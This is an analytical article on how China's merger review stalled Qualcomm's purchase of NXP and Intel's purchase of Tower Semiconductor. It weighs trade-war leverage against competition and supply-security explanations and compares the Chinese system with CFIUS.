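# Merger review as leverage in the chip industry: China, Qualcomm–NXP and Intel–Tower Semiconductor

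## How Chinese merger review can stop a foreign chip deal, and how it compares with CFIUS

In July 2018 the US chip designer Qualcomm gave up its $44 billion purchase of NXP Semiconductors, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and payment cards. In August 2023 Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), had not approved either deal by the date when the companies' contracts let them withdraw, though no government had prohibited either one.

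NXP Semiconductors (2018) said its deal with Qualcomm ended because SAMR had not approved it. Intel (2023) attributed the end of its Tower deal to "the inability to obtain in a timely manner the regulatory approvals" the agreement required, without naming China. An Associated Press report published by Fortune, *Intel is backing off a $5.4 billion deal* (2023), did name China.

### Why the buyer of a Dutch company files in Beijing

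Merger control is the rule that large mergers need a competition authority's approval before they close. Most large economies apply such a rule to companies that sell enough within their borders, wherever they are headquartered. China's rule is in the National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), in force since 2008 and amended in 2022. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) ran merger control until 2018, when a government reorganisation moved the work to SAMR during the Qualcomm–NXP review.

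Whether a deal must be filed depends on the companies' revenue. Under the thresholds in force in both 2018 and 2023, at least two of the companies each had to have more than 400 million yuan (about $57 million) of revenue in China in the previous financial year, and all the companies together needed more than 10 billion yuan worldwide or more than 2 billion yuan in China. On 26 January 2024 the three figures rose to 800 million, 12 billion and 4 billion yuan. The new figures are in the State Council's *国务院关于经营者集中申报标准的规定* (2024), the cabinet's rules on filing thresholds, and Han Kun Law Offices' *经营者集中申报标准迎来调整* (2024) compares them with the old ones. Some press accounts of the Intel deal wrongly cite 800 million yuan. As Freshfields' *China revises its merger control filing thresholds for the first time* (2024) points out, the thresholds had not changed since 2008, and the increase came five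 months after Intel had given up the deal.

Revenue counts as Chinese if the customer is in China (Bai and Man, 2025, *Merger Control in China*), so revenue from a Dutch chip sold to a phone factory in Shenzhen counts. Qualcomm and Intel each sell billions of dollars' worth of chips in China every year. To meet the review threshold, the target then needed only $57 million in Chinese revenue, which is not much for a company whose customers build electronics.

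Deals that have little to do with China are not exempt from filing. In 2020 SAMR fined Taiwan Cement and the Turkish group OYAK for failing to notify it of a Dutch-incorporated joint venture that was to make cement around the Mediterranean.

Qualcomm's purchase agreement made regulatory approvals, including China's, a condition of closing. If the companies had closed without China's approval, SAMR could have ordered them to undo the merger, and a firm that earns much of its income in China has other reasons not to defy the country's market regulator. The fine would have been trivial. Before August 2022 the maximum was 500,000 yuan (under $80,000), which SAMR imposed on the internet company Tencent in 2021. Today the fine can reach 10 percent of a year's revenue if the deal harms competition.

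### From filing to decision

The legal time limit for a review starts to run only when SAMR accepts the filing as complete, and SAMR has no deadline for doing so. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide whose China chapters come from two Chinese law firms, puts the wait between filing and acceptance at one to two months. Bai and Man warn that it can last several months, depending in part on SAMR's own priorities.

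The preliminary review, known as phase I, then lasts up to 30 days. If SAMR wants a closer look, it opens phase II, which lasts up to 90 days. It can extend phase II by 60 more days, which lawyers call phase III, if the companies consent, their documents are inaccurate or circumstances change materially. The maximum for all three phases is 180 calendar days. Phase II was the same length in 2018, under the older text in the National People's Congress' *Anti-monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). The companies may not close the deal during the review, but they may close it if SAMR lets a phase run out without deciding.

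Few filings come close to day 180. In 2025 SAMR concluded 706 cases and cleared 687 of them without conditions, after about 25 days on average. It attached conditions to five and prohibited one, and the companies withdrew the other 13. The single prohibition is a poor measure of SAMR's power, because a deal that lapses during review is not counted as prohibited.

In a hard case, most of the time goes on consultation and bargaining. The official handling the case asks other ministries, customers, suppliers, competitors and trade associations for their views, and can hold hearings. For a chip merger, those consulted include Chinese customers and competitors of the merging companies, and officials whose job is to build up the domestic industry. The case handler then writes an internal report recommending a decision, and superiors sign it off. SAMR has published no guidance on how it decides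 internally. Bai and Man observe that complex cases increasingly stall while the regulator waits for comments from other parts of the government. When a review is delayed, outsiders cannot tell who is objecting, or whether the objection concerns prices, domestic industry or foreign policy.

If SAMR has concerns, it tells the companies and asks them to propose remedies. These may be structural, such as selling a business, or promises about conduct, such as continuing to supply Chinese customers on fair terms. Conduct promises usually bind the company for five to ten years. SAMR can suggest remedies but cannot force the companies to accept them, so a conditional approval needs both sides to agree. They do most of this negotiating in phase III. If the companies offer nothing adequate, the rules call for SAMR to prohibit the deal.

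### The legal test

SAMR must prohibit a merger that "has or may have the effect of eliminating or restricting competition". It may allow the deal if the companies prove that its benefits for competition clearly outweigh the harm, or that it serves the public interest. Bai and Man note that other major jurisdictions test whether the loss of competition is significant or substantial. The Chinese test has no such qualifier, so a modest effect is enough.

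Article 33 lists the factors the regulator must weigh. Most of them, such as market shares, concentration, barriers to entry and effects on consumers, would be familiar to EU and US regulators. The fifth is "the impact of the concentration on the development of the national economy". The implementing rules spell this out as economic efficiency, economic scale and the development of the relevant industries, and according to Chambers, reviews can extend to industrial policy and national security. The clause was already in the law in 2018. A SAMR official who worries about a merger's effect on Chinese chipmakers is therefore applying the statute. This also makes the official's motives hard to judge, because SAMR can give a lawful reason for almost any objection to a semiconductor deal.

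### Withdraw and refile, stop-the-clock and call-in

Reviews often needed more than 180 days, but before 2022 SAMR could not extend the period. Companies therefore withdrew their filing near the deadline and submitted it again, which restarted the clock. Bai and Man count 26 conditionally approved deals that were withdrawn and refiled, nine of which took more than a year to review. NXP had already been through a withdrawal and refiling when it bought Freescale, as had Intel when it sold its flash-memory business to SK Hynix.

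Refiling is formally voluntary, but companies have little to gain by refusing, since a regulator that has run out of time and is not satisfied can still prohibit the deal. In April 2018 Qualcomm (2018) announced that it and NXP had withdrawn and refiled at MOFCOM's request. Waiting can also force companies to repeat reviews elsewhere, and Qualcomm reported in the same announcement that it had had to refile with the US antitrust authorities and obtain their clearance a second time.

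The 2022 amendment gave SAMR a more direct way to extend a review, known as stop-the-clock. SAMR can suspend the review period if the companies fail to supply documents it has requested, if new facts emerge that it needs to verify, or if proposed conditions need more assessment and the companies ask for a pause. The count resumes when the reason for the suspension no longer applies. Bai and Man find that this has in effect replaced withdraw and refile. Companies no longer have to submit a filing that is new in name only, but the 180-day limit no longer fixes how long a review can last in calendar time, because suspended days don't count.

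The same amendment wrote the call-in power into the law. SAMR can demand a filing for a deal below the revenue thresholds if there is evidence that the deal may restrict competition. Companies that have not yet closed must then wait for clearance, and those that have closed get 120 days to file. The cabinet's threshold rules had long required the authority to investigate such deals, but the companies now have an explicit duty to notify. SAMR has since used the power on chip-related deals, so it can still review small semiconductor purchases despite the higher thresholds of 2024.

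### Two clocks

A deal can go ahead if the regulator doesn't decide by the legal deadline, but Qualcomm–NXP and Intel–Tower ended without a decision because the companies had also set deadlines of their own. A merger agreement has an end date (also called the outside date), after which either side may walk away if approvals are missing. If that date comes before the regulator's deadline, the regulator can lawfully let the deal lapse by not deciding.

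SAMR said that its current review period for Qualcomm and NXP would end on 15 August 2018 and that the extended deadline was 14 October, according to *China says it is still open to talks on scrapped Qualcomm-NXP takeover* (Jourdan, 2018). These dates are 60 days apart, the length of phase III, so 15 August was day 120, which puts the start of the new clock at 17 April. When the companies refiled, they had moved their end date from 25 April to 25 July, at 11:59 p.m. New York time.

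So the end date fell on day 99 of a possible 180. SAMR had missed no deadline, as it had three more weeks before phase II ran out and another 60 days after that if it could extend the review. It had said nothing by the time the agreement expired. On 27 July, after Qualcomm had ended the deal and paid the fee for doing so, SAMR said that Qualcomm's latest proposals had not resolved its competition concerns and that it hoped to find a solution "within the review period".

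SAMR did not need to refuse the deal to stop it. Yet the companies had refiled in April knowing that a full review could last until October, and they still chose an end date in July. They could have agreed on another extension, but the deal had been pending since October 2016, and each extension would have kept both businesses waiting with no assurance of a decision.

The same calculation isn't possible for Intel and Tower because SAMR gave no dates. The two companies signed in February 2022, and their end date was 15 August 2023, eighteen months later. Tower Semiconductor's *Tower Announces Termination of Intel Acquisition Agreement* (2023) records that the date passed with "no indications regarding certain required regulatory approval". The stop-the-clock rule took effect during those eighteen months, so even a review that began early might not have finished by the end date.

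Both agreements required the buyer to pay the target a termination fee if the deal failed for a reason named in the contract. Qualcomm owed NXP $2 billion, about 4.5 percent of the price, due by 9 a.m. on the day after the end date. Intel owed Tower $353 million, about 6.5 percent. Targets ask for such a fee because a long review leaves customers and staff unsure who will own the company. In these two cases, American companies paid a Dutch and an Israeli company because Chinese approval was missing, while SAMR paid nothing and had no decision to defend.

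### CFIUS

The United States also screens corporate purchases, and it had stopped two chip deals in the year before Qualcomm gave up on NXP. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its other voting members are the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and State, and the White House offices for trade and for science and technology. It operates under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which Congress overhauled in August 2018.

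CFIUS has 45 days for a review and 45 more for an investigation, with 15 extra days in exceptional cases. Until the 2018 overhaul, the review stage lasted 30 days. The committee can clear a deal or negotiate safeguards, but to prohibit one permanently it must refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Most filings are voluntary, but a company that closes a deal without filing risks a presidential order to sell the business years later.

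In September 2017 President Trump prohibited the $1.3 billion purchase of Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon maker of programmable chips, by Canyon Bridge, an investment firm backed by Chinese state money. This was the kind of deal CFIUS was meant to review. Broadcom's hostile bid for Qualcomm, worth about $117 billion, was more unusual because Broadcom was then based in Singapore and no Chinese buyer was involved. Before the companies had reached any agreement, CFIUS ordered Qualcomm to postpone the shareholders' meeting at which Broadcom hoped to win control of the board. The Treasury wrote in a letter of 5 March 2018 that Broadcom might cut Qualcomm's research spending, and that a weaker Qualcomm would leave room for the Chinese company Huawei to set the standards for 5G mobile networks. Trump prohibited the takeover a week later.

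In the Broadcom case, the stated risk was the decline of Qualcomm, a leading American chip company. American officials treated the country's industrial position in chips as a matter of national security, much as Chinese law treats China's as a matter for merger review. CFIUS had no authority over Qualcomm's bid for NXP or Intel's bid for Tower because both buyers were American.

| | China's merger control | CFIUS |
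|---|---|---|
| Deals it reaches | Mergers of any nationality above the revenue thresholds, and smaller ones that SAMR calls in | Foreign purchases of US businesses, including some minority stakes |
| Legal test | Possible harm to competition, with effects on the national economy among the factors | Threat to US national security |
| Who decides | SAMR | The committee clears deals or sets terms; only the president can prohibit |
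| What the authorities publish | Reasoned decisions for prohibitions and conditional approvals; a bare list of other clearances | Presidential orders and yearly statistics |
| Court review | Yes, after an appeal to SAMR itself | Not of the president's findings; limited review of procedure |
| How a deal ends | A prohibition, or a lapse at the companies' end date | A presidential order, or withdrawal by the companies |

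On paper, the Chinese system gives companies more access to the courts than the US system does. In 2014 a US appeals court held, in a case brought by the Chinese-owned firm Ralls, that a buyer must be able to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but courts still cannot review the president's judgement about national security. In China a company can challenge a merger decision in court. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on the first such challenge by a company in the merger, the drugmaker Tobishi, in March 2025. SAMR won, and Chambers knows of no successful challenge. The right is of little use in a case like Qualcomm's, where SAMR made no decision that the company could contest.

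CFIUS reviews also often end without a public order, because many buyers withdraw once officials tell them they will recommend a prohibition. But if a buyer refuses to withdraw, the president has to sign a public order to block the deal, as happened with Lattice and Broadcom. China's regulator can stop a deal without issuing any decision, as long as the companies' deadline for closing passes before the regulator has to rule.

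### China's own security review

China has a closer legal counterpart to CFIUS, separate from merger control. Under rules in force since January 2021, foreign investors need clearance before they invest in defence-related fields or take control of Chinese businesses in areas such as key technologies and important information technology. An office in the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, runs these reviews. The rules cover direct and indirect investment within China, so they don't readily apply to the purchase of a company based abroad, such as NXP in Eindhoven or Tower in Migdal HaEmek.

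Its most prominent use so far came on 27 April 2026, when the office prohibited the purchase of Manus by the US company Meta and ordered the parties to reverse it. Meta had announced the purchase in December 2025. Manus makes AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. Its founders started it in China and later moved its base to Singapore. The office did not disclose its concerns. The Chambers guide, in a part written by lawyers at King & Wood, suggests that the office objected to critical technology and data passing to an overseas company.

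## The view that China withheld approval as leverage

On 26 July 2018, the day Qualcomm ended its bid for NXP, Qualcomm's chief executive, Steve Mollenkopf, told CNBC that the company had got caught up in a trade war. Manners (2018), in *Qualcomm-NXP deal off*, quotes him as saying, "We obviously got caught up in something that was above us." The US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, called the outcome disappointing and asked for fair treatment of American firms. Andrew Gilholm, an analyst at the consultancy Control Risks, told Jourdan that many people following the deal thought relations between Washington and Beijing had become the main obstacle, ahead of any effect on competition.

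People who hold this view think China withheld an approval it would otherwise have given, because of something the US government had done or might do. Some think Beijing was keeping the approval to trade for a concession, and others think it was punishing the United States for tariffs or export controls. In *Merger Control in China Following the Termination of Qualcomm/NXP*, lawyers at the firm McDermott leaned towards punishment but only called a political motive plausible. They described Qualcomm as a good candidate for retaliation because President Trump had blocked Broadcom's bid for it only months earlier, showing how much Washington valued the company. They still expected the case to be an outlier.

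Mollenkopf is the most important witness, since his company had been negotiating with the regulator. But he also had a reason to blame politics, because Qualcomm was about to pay NXP $2 billion over the failed deal and the other explanation was that it had offered the regulator too little. He was more guarded with investors in Qualcomm's *QCOM Q3 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), on the evening of 25 July. He told them the company had weighed the risk of waiting longer against the chance of a change in "the current geopolitical environment", and did not expect one soon. When an analyst asked whether Qualcomm could do any deals until the tariff dispute eased, he replied that he wasn't sure there was anything particular about this transaction and attributed the outcome to the wider environment. In these remarks he was inferring the reason from events, and he cited no Chinese official who had said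 it was tariffs.

### Qualcomm and NXP, 2016 to 2018

Qualcomm agreed to buy NXP in October 2016 for $110 a share. Qualcomm made most of its money from phones and wanted NXP's car-chip business. The two companies sold few competing products, and Qualcomm told investors it expected the deal to close by the end of 2017.

Qualcomm's purchase of NXP was already running late before the trade war began. In October 2017 a reporter asked Qualcomm's CEO, Steve Mollenkopf, about regulators delaying the deal, and he said he was not worried (Gharib, 2017, *Qualcomm CEO Steve Mollenkopf Navigates Landmark Deals and Disputes*). The US Federal Trade Commission had cleared the purchase without an in-depth inquiry, but neither China nor the European Commission had approved it. The Commission did so on 18 January 2018, with conditions, which left China's as the only one of the nine required approvals still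 missing. In February Qualcomm raised its offer to $127.50 a share, or $44 billion in total, because the hedge fund Elliott Management and other investors who had bought into NXP were holding out for more.

On 16 April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies for seven years from selling components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones. ZTE had broken US sanctions on Iran, and it could not build its products without American parts, including Qualcomm's processors. MOFCOM, which was still reviewing the NXP deal, responded that it was ready to take "necessary steps" to protect Chinese companies. Qualcomm and NXP refiled that month at MOFCOM's request, but this is weak evidence of a political motive because refiling was routine in long reviews. The deal later ended when it passed its July deadline, which NXP had demanded in return for extending the agreement.

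On Sunday 13 May Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business. Bloomberg then reported, in *China Is Said to Restart Review of Qualcomm's NXP Purchase*, that according to unnamed people familiar with the matter, Chinese officials had shelved the review because of the trade tensions and had now resumed it, with instructions to hurry. This report ties the deal most closely to ZTE. However, it does not date the instructions, so the restart may have come before Trump's message, and the two governments could have been preparing both moves in the same negotiation.

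NXP's shares rose 12 percent on the news, to $110.74, still well below Qualcomm's offer. If NXP on its own was worth about $96.79 a share, its price after the deal failed, investors thought approval was slightly less likely than not.

Events in the ZTE and Qualcomm cases coincided again on Friday 25 May. The Trump administration announced that it would lift the ban if ZTE paid a $1.3 billion fine and changed its management, and Qualcomm's representatives met the regulator in Beijing the same day. Meyer (2018), in *The World's Biggest Ever Semiconductor Merger May Be Back on Track*, reports that Reuters's unnamed sources said the talks had been productive, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s said approval would come within days.

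On 6 July the United States began charging tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods, and within days it threatened tariffs on another $200 billion. McDermott's lawyers write that the review ran into difficulty after that month's tariff threats. Bloomberg's *Qualcomm to Scrap NXP Bid; China Fails to OK as Time Expires* reports that Washington also lifted the ZTE ban in July, which people following the deal had regarded as the precondition for China's approval. The agreement reached its end date on 25 July without a decision from SAMR, and Qualcomm paid the $2 billion termination fee the next day.

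China's commerce ministry denied any link to the trade dispute, and SAMR cited competition concerns. Four months later, on 1 December, Xi and Trump met for dinner in Buenos Aires and agreed a 90-day truce on tariffs. The White House reported that Xi was "open to approving" the Qualcomm purchase if it came before him again. A Qualcomm spokesperson said the company was grateful but considered the matter closed (Meyer, 2018, *U.S. and China Talk Up Qualcomm-NXP Merger*).

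### How much of the Qualcomm story is on record

The ZTE ban, the refiling, Trump's message, the tariffs, the lapse and the White House statement are public. The claims that the review stopped because of trade tensions, resumed as they eased and came within days of approval rest on unnamed sources. Without those claims, the public record shows that the regulator asked for a refiling in April and had not approved the deal by late July. Three news organisations heard similar accounts in May, so the review probably did resume. But the same few people could have spoken to all three, and anyone who wanted the deal to close had a reason to sound hopeful.

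The White House statement is stronger evidence, because a government published it under its own name and it directly concerns the approval. If the account is right, Xi saw merger clearance as something he could offer during trade talks. Qualcomm had made no new offer to the regulator since July, and the only thing known to have changed was China's relations with Washington. This is hard to reconcile with SAMR deciding the case on competition grounds alone.

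Still, the statement was the American side's paraphrase of a dinner conversation, and the Trump administration wanted to present the evening as a success. Xi also gave up nothing by making the offer if he knew that the deal would not be revived. And although he could overrule his competition authority in December, he had not necessarily done so in July. SAMR may have had real objections that Xi was later prepared to set aside.

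The ZTE episode also somewhat weakens the bargaining version of this view. If China was withholding approval to secure ZTE's rescue, then the United States delivered its side in July and got nothing back. Supporters of this version can answer that the new tariffs changed the terms, which may well be true. But then the theory fits either outcome, since they could have explained an approval in July as China's return for ZTE's rescue, just as they explain the lack of one as a response to the tariffs.

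Bloomberg also reported a third possibility, raised by Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. In May, Rasgon thought China's most logical course was to approve the deal eventually while extracting as much as possible from Qualcomm. Chinese companies feared that Qualcomm would extend its patent licensing into mobile payments and self-driving cars, and the regulator was considering remedies to protect them. A regulator seeking such concessions would be using its power over Qualcomm, whether or not it also meant to send Washington a message.

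### Intel and Tower, 2022 to 2023

Intel agreed to buy Tower for $5.4 billion on 15 February 2022 and aimed to close the deal by the first quarter of 2023. On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. These controls went much further than the ban on ZTE because they restricted a whole country's access to a technology. China had not approved the deal by early 2023, so the companies extended their deadline.

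In April 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that SAMR was slowing its reviews of mergers involving American companies and making demands about how those companies did business in China. eMarketer's *Beijing's antitrust arm stalls merger review process*, a summary of the story, names Intel's purchase of Tower among the deals affected and describes the delays as retaliation for US sanctions. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, travelled to China in July to try to win over the regulator. That month China also restricted exports of two metals used in chips, shortly before a visit by the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen.

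On 9 August President Biden signed an order restricting American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing and artificial intelligence. Six days later the Tower agreement reached its end date, and on 16 August the companies announced that it was over, which cost Intel the $353 million termination fee. The Associated Press wrote in Fortune that SAMR appeared to have delayed American mergers in response to the export controls. *Does Failure of Intel Transaction Hint as to China's Position*, by a lawyer at the firm Loeb, calls the lapse only "potentially" a response to US limits on investment in China, and says it is unclear whether it reflected a general policy or this deal alone.

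The investment order can explain very little, because the deal was already more than four months behind Intel's original schedule when Biden signed it. At most, the order ended any chance of a last-minute approval. The export controls are a better explanation, since they came before the first missed target and badly hurt China's chip industry.

The record is also thinner than in Qualcomm's case. SAMR published no reasons for failing to approve the Tower deal. Intel's announcement did not blame politics or mention any demands from SAMR, and there was no counterpart to Xi's remark. The leverage view depends mainly on the *Journal*'s report for evidence of what happened inside the review, and that report is ambiguous. A demand about business in China could be meant to blunt US export controls, which would make it leverage in the sense used here. It could also be an ordinary condition of approval,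 such as a promise to keep supplying Chinese customers.

### Timing and motive

The timing of the setbacks is weak evidence that China withheld approval as leverage. In both chronologies, each setback for a merger comes soon after a hostile act by Washington, but there were so many such acts in 2018 and again in 2022–23 that almost any delay would have followed one. The NXP agreement was open for 21 months and the Tower agreement for 18, so even a review that stalled for ordinary reasons would have come close to a tariff, a sanction or an export rule.

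The best argument from timing comes from the Qualcomm review between April and July 2018. Press reports roughly describe a review that sped up when relations improved and slowed when they soured, which would be harder to attribute to chance. But this evidence covers a single deal over about three months, and every reported development inside the review comes from the unnamed sources. The Tower case offers no similar test, because relations were poor for most of the period and nobody reported the review speeding up.

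There was also a bureaucratic reason for the NXP review to stop and start. SAMR took over at least part of MOFCOM's antitrust work on Monday 14 May, the day after Trump's message about ZTE. An office about to lose its cases may stop working on them, and the new office may then resume them. This wouldn't explain why approval didn't come in June or July, but it would explain some of the stopping and starting that observers attributed to diplomacy.

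A harder problem for the leverage view is that US policy could have changed how Chinese officials judged the mergers themselves. The ban on ZTE showed that the US could bring a large Chinese company close to collapse by cutting off its chip supply. After that, Chinese officials would have had good reason to worry about another supplier passing into American ownership, even if they had no wish to punish anyone. The 2022 export controls would have given them the same reason to worry about Intel buying Tower. In both cases, China's delay would follow the US action, as the leverage view predicts, but the motive would be security of supply.

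Timing alone therefore supports a weaker claim than Mollenkopf's. US policy very probably affected how China handled the NXP deal, and it may have affected the Tower deal. Showing that China was using the approvals against Washington requires evidence of intent. The White House's account of Xi's remark is the only public evidence in either case that comes close to showing it.

### What the failures cost

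Qualcomm expected the $2 billion fee to reduce its earnings by about $1.35 a share, more than the $1.01 a share it had just reported for a whole quarter, excluding certain items. The main loss, however, was the car-chip business it had wanted to buy. Qualcomm also authorised $30 billion of share buybacks and had completed $22.6 billion of them by December, according to TechNode's *Xi Open to Approving Qualcomm-NXP Deal if Presented Again* (2018). The buybacks mostly returned cash that Qualcomm had set aside to pay for NXP, although accounts of the failed deal sometimes include them in its cost.

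Qualcomm set about building its own car-chip business. When it announced the end of the merger in July 2018, it reported that carmakers and their suppliers had chosen its chips for future models in deals worth $5 billion, up from $3 billion in January. More than half of that was for infotainment, the screens and audio systems in the dashboard, while NXP's car-chip business was much broader.

NXP received the termination fee and remained independent. Its managers had stopped holding earnings calls while the deal was pending, and they had to persuade customers and investors that the company could succeed alone. After the bid collapsed, NXP's shares traded about 24 percent below Qualcomm's offer, and the company launched a large share buyback of its own.

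The fee was small for Intel, but Tower had been part of its plan to build a foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Tower would have given Intel more capacity and opportunities to grow in the United States, Israel, Italy and Japan. When the deal lapsed, Stuart Pann, the head of Intel's foundry unit, said the company still aimed to be the world's second-largest external foundry by the end of the decade. Intel has stayed in the business. In its second-quarter results, Intel (2026), its current chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, named the foundry network among the company's sources of future growth.

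Tower's shareholders gained from the deal's failure. Globes' *Tower hiring 150 employees in Israel* (2026) reports that the company was worth $18.9 billion at the end of October 2026, three and a half times what Intel had agreed to pay. Demand for its silicon photonics, chips that carry data as light, had helped lift quarterly revenue to $526 million. The shares fell 63.5 percent in six months, then rose 18 percent on 23 November, according to Globes' *Huang's Nvidia comeback sends Tower soaring* (2026).

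In September 2023, weeks after the merger failed, Intel announced an agreement to make chips for Tower's customers at its factory in New Mexico. Tower would spend up to $300 million on equipment to install there. The agreement gave Intel a foundry customer and Tower more capacity, with no change of ownership. But in February 2026 Tower Semiconductor (2026) disclosed that Intel did not intend to perform the agreement and that the companies were in mediation. Tower was redirecting the affected customers to its factory in Japan, where it had originally qualified their production.

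## The view that competition and chip supply decided the reviews

Chinese officials always said that the Qualcomm case was about competition. On 19 April 2018 Gao Feng, a spokesman for MOFCOM, said the merger might have a major impact on the market, and that the ministry had talked with Qualcomm about limiting the harm (Xinhua's *China reviewing Qualcomm's bid to buy NXP Semiconductors* (2018)). Investigators had put Qualcomm's proposed remedies to a market test, in which an authority asks customers, competitors and others whether they would work. They concluded that the plan "has difficulty resolving the related market competition problems". Tan's *China Casts Doubt on Greenlighting Qualcomm-NXP Deal Before Deadline* reports that Gao said the ministry needed "a huge amount of time to investigate", which made approval by July doubtful. Associated Press' *China* (2018) reports that he did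 not say what Qualcomm had offered or what was wrong with it, and did not respond when a reporter asked whether the trade dispute had influenced the review.

He did answer that question on 26 July, after the agreement had expired. He said the case was an anti-monopoly matter with no connection to trade friction, and referred reporters to SAMR for anything further (Yicai Global). SAMR issued a statement the next day offering further talks. It called the companies' decision to give up "regrettable" and said it had told Qualcomm that the latest plan did not resolve the competition issues. The news agency AFP adds in *China dodges blame for Qualcomm-NXP merger demise* (2018) that Chinese regulators thought the deal would have created a virtual monopoly.

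### How far to believe the official account

Andrew Gilholm of Control Risks guessed that SAMR issued its statement to counter the impression of a politicised review, not to revive the deal (Jourdan). Isaac Stone Fish of the Asia Society called it "very classic Beijing strategy" that gave China "somewhat plausible deniability" (Bloomberg, *China Deflects Blame for Qualcomm Nixing $44 Billion NXP Deal*). Both may well be right, since SAMR gave up nothing by offering more talks after both companies had declared the deal dead.

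The regulator's July statement could protect its image and still be true, and the competition objection was months older than the statement. On 21 March, almost four weeks before the US ban on ZTE, Telecompaper's *Qualcomm takeover of NXP hits hurdle in China* (2018) relayed a Bloomberg report that MOFCOM had found Qualcomm's remedies insufficient and asked for more. Many Chinese companies wanted the ministry to block the deal. So officials did not invent the objection in July to cover a political decision. Politics may still have influenced the review, since Washington had been investigating China's technology practices since August 2017, but Qualcomm had trouble with the regulator before the worst of the US–China dispute.

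The denial of any link to trade is much weaker evidence, because officials would have issued it whether or not it was true. SAMR used similar language in October 2025, when it called its investigation of Qualcomm's purchase of the chip firm Autotalks routine (CGTN's *China regulator says Qualcomm investigation is routine* (2025)), while The Economist's *China aims antitrust law at US* treated the same investigation as a trade weapon. The 2018 denial also conflicts with a report in the Taipei Times (2018) that officials had shelved the NXP review in reaction to trade tensions. But unnamed sources were not always reliable about this deal. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese regulators approve Qualcomm purchase of NXP for US$44 billion, sources say* cited two who said MOFCOM had already approved it, but the companies never received an approval.

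More seriously, the official account never identified the remaining problem. SAMR made no decision, so it published no reasoning. The European Commission's review of the same deal is the best public guide to what might have worried SAMR.

### How the merger could have shut out rivals

Every smartphone has a baseband chip, which connects it to the mobile network. In 2016 Qualcomm took 60–70 percent of worldwide revenue from baseband chips for 4G phones, excluding chips that phone makers produced for themselves. NXP sold two other kinds of smartphone chip. Near-field communication (NFC) chips exchange data over a few centimetres, so that the owner can pay by holding the phone to a till, and secure elements protect the payment data in separate hardware. NXP had 70–80 percent of the revenue for NFC chips and 60–70 percent for secure elements. It also owned MIFARE, a technology that many cities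 use for contactless transport tickets. *Qualcomm/NXP* (Sangha, 2019), an analysis written at the consultancy AlixPartners, takes these figures from the Commission's decision.

Qualcomm had stopped shipping its own NFC chips in 2016, so the merger would hardly have removed a competitor. The worry was that Qualcomm would use its strength in one product to win sales in another. For instance, it could sell its baseband chip together with NXP's chips for less than their separate prices, which economists call mixed bundling. Phone makers would benefit from the discount at first. But a company that made only NFC chips might be unable to match it and might leave the market, and Qualcomm could then charge more.

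The Commission thought that Qualcomm would probably bundle but that bundling alone would do little damage. Phone makers liked to mix suppliers. Apple bought baseband chips from both Qualcomm and Intel, and Huawei bought secure elements from NXP and from its own subsidiary HiSilicon. Rivals could also team up to offer bundles. The Taiwanese company MediaTek, whose share of the baseband market had grown from under 5 percent to 20–30 percent in two years, was already combining its chips with another firm's NFC technology.

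MIFARE changed the Commission's conclusion. Transport operators that had installed MIFARE equipment could not easily replace it, and the Commission expected phone makers to want all their secure elements to support it. Rival chipmakers therefore needed a licence from NXP. Companies whose patents are essential to an industry standard usually have to license them on fair terms, but MIFARE was not part of such a standard. The merged company could have raised the fee or refused a licence, and phone makers would not have wanted a rival's chip without one. NXP could have done this before the merger, but it had no baseband business that would gain from weakening rival chipmakers.

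The Commission also feared that Qualcomm would make its baseband chips less compatible with other suppliers' products. A baseband chip has to exchange commands with the NFC chip and secure element, and Qualcomm could have withheld the technical information that other suppliers needed to make this work well. Phone makers using Qualcomm's baseband chips would then have had a reason to buy NXP's chips too.

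Sangha finds gaps in the Commission's published reasoning, but does not think the Commission reached the wrong answer. The Commission did not estimate how large the harm would be, or explain why buyers as powerful as Apple and Samsung would accept such treatment instead of moving to another baseband supplier. It relied heavily on internal documents that it removed from the public version of its decision, including a Qualcomm email suggesting that worse MIFARE terms would make rivals less competitive.

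### What other authorities required

The Commission's press release of January 2018, reprinted in WiredGov's *Mergers*, sets out the conditions of its approval. Qualcomm had to license MIFARE for eight years on terms at least as good as the existing ones. For the same period, its baseband chips had to work as well with other companies' NFC chips and secure elements as with NXP's, and NXP's chips had to work as well with other companies' baseband chips as with Qualcomm's. Qualcomm also agreed not to buy NXP's standard-essential NFC patents or some of its other NFC patents. NXP would transfer these to a third party, which had to license them without royalties for three years. Qualcomm could keep some further NFC patents if it licensed them free of charge and did not enforce them against other companies. The Commission was initially also concerned about car chips, but its investigation did not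 confirm those concerns.

Qualcomm also had to revise its offer in Brussels. It made its first formal offer on 5 October 2017, and the European Commission began a market test the next day. Because of the replies, Qualcomm submitted a revised offer on 10 November, then amended it three more times. The Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* also records that the Commission twice suspended its deadline because Qualcomm had not supplied information. It is therefore ordinary for a market test to go badly in a difficult review, as MOFCOM's did.

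Other authorities differed over the same merger. The US Federal Trade Commission saw no need for an in-depth inquiry and had finished its review by April 2017. Taiwan's regulator cleared the deal two months later, and Qualcomm (2017) quotes its finding that the main competitors had their own global supply chains. South Korea, the home of Samsung, approved the deal on the same day as the European Commission, and Qualcomm (2018) said it had accepted all the conditions both authorities required. These disagreements had nothing to do with a trade war, and they make it quite believable that Chinese officials saw a competition problem that the Americans did not.

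Promises resolved the competition concerns in Europe, which weakens the official account. McDermott's lawyers thought the same approach could have worked in China, whose regulators had usually followed the European Union's lead in large mergers. Concerns about bundling and MIFARE explain why SAMR would have wanted conditions, but not why 21 months passed without agreement on any, unless China had a concern that the European remedies did not address.

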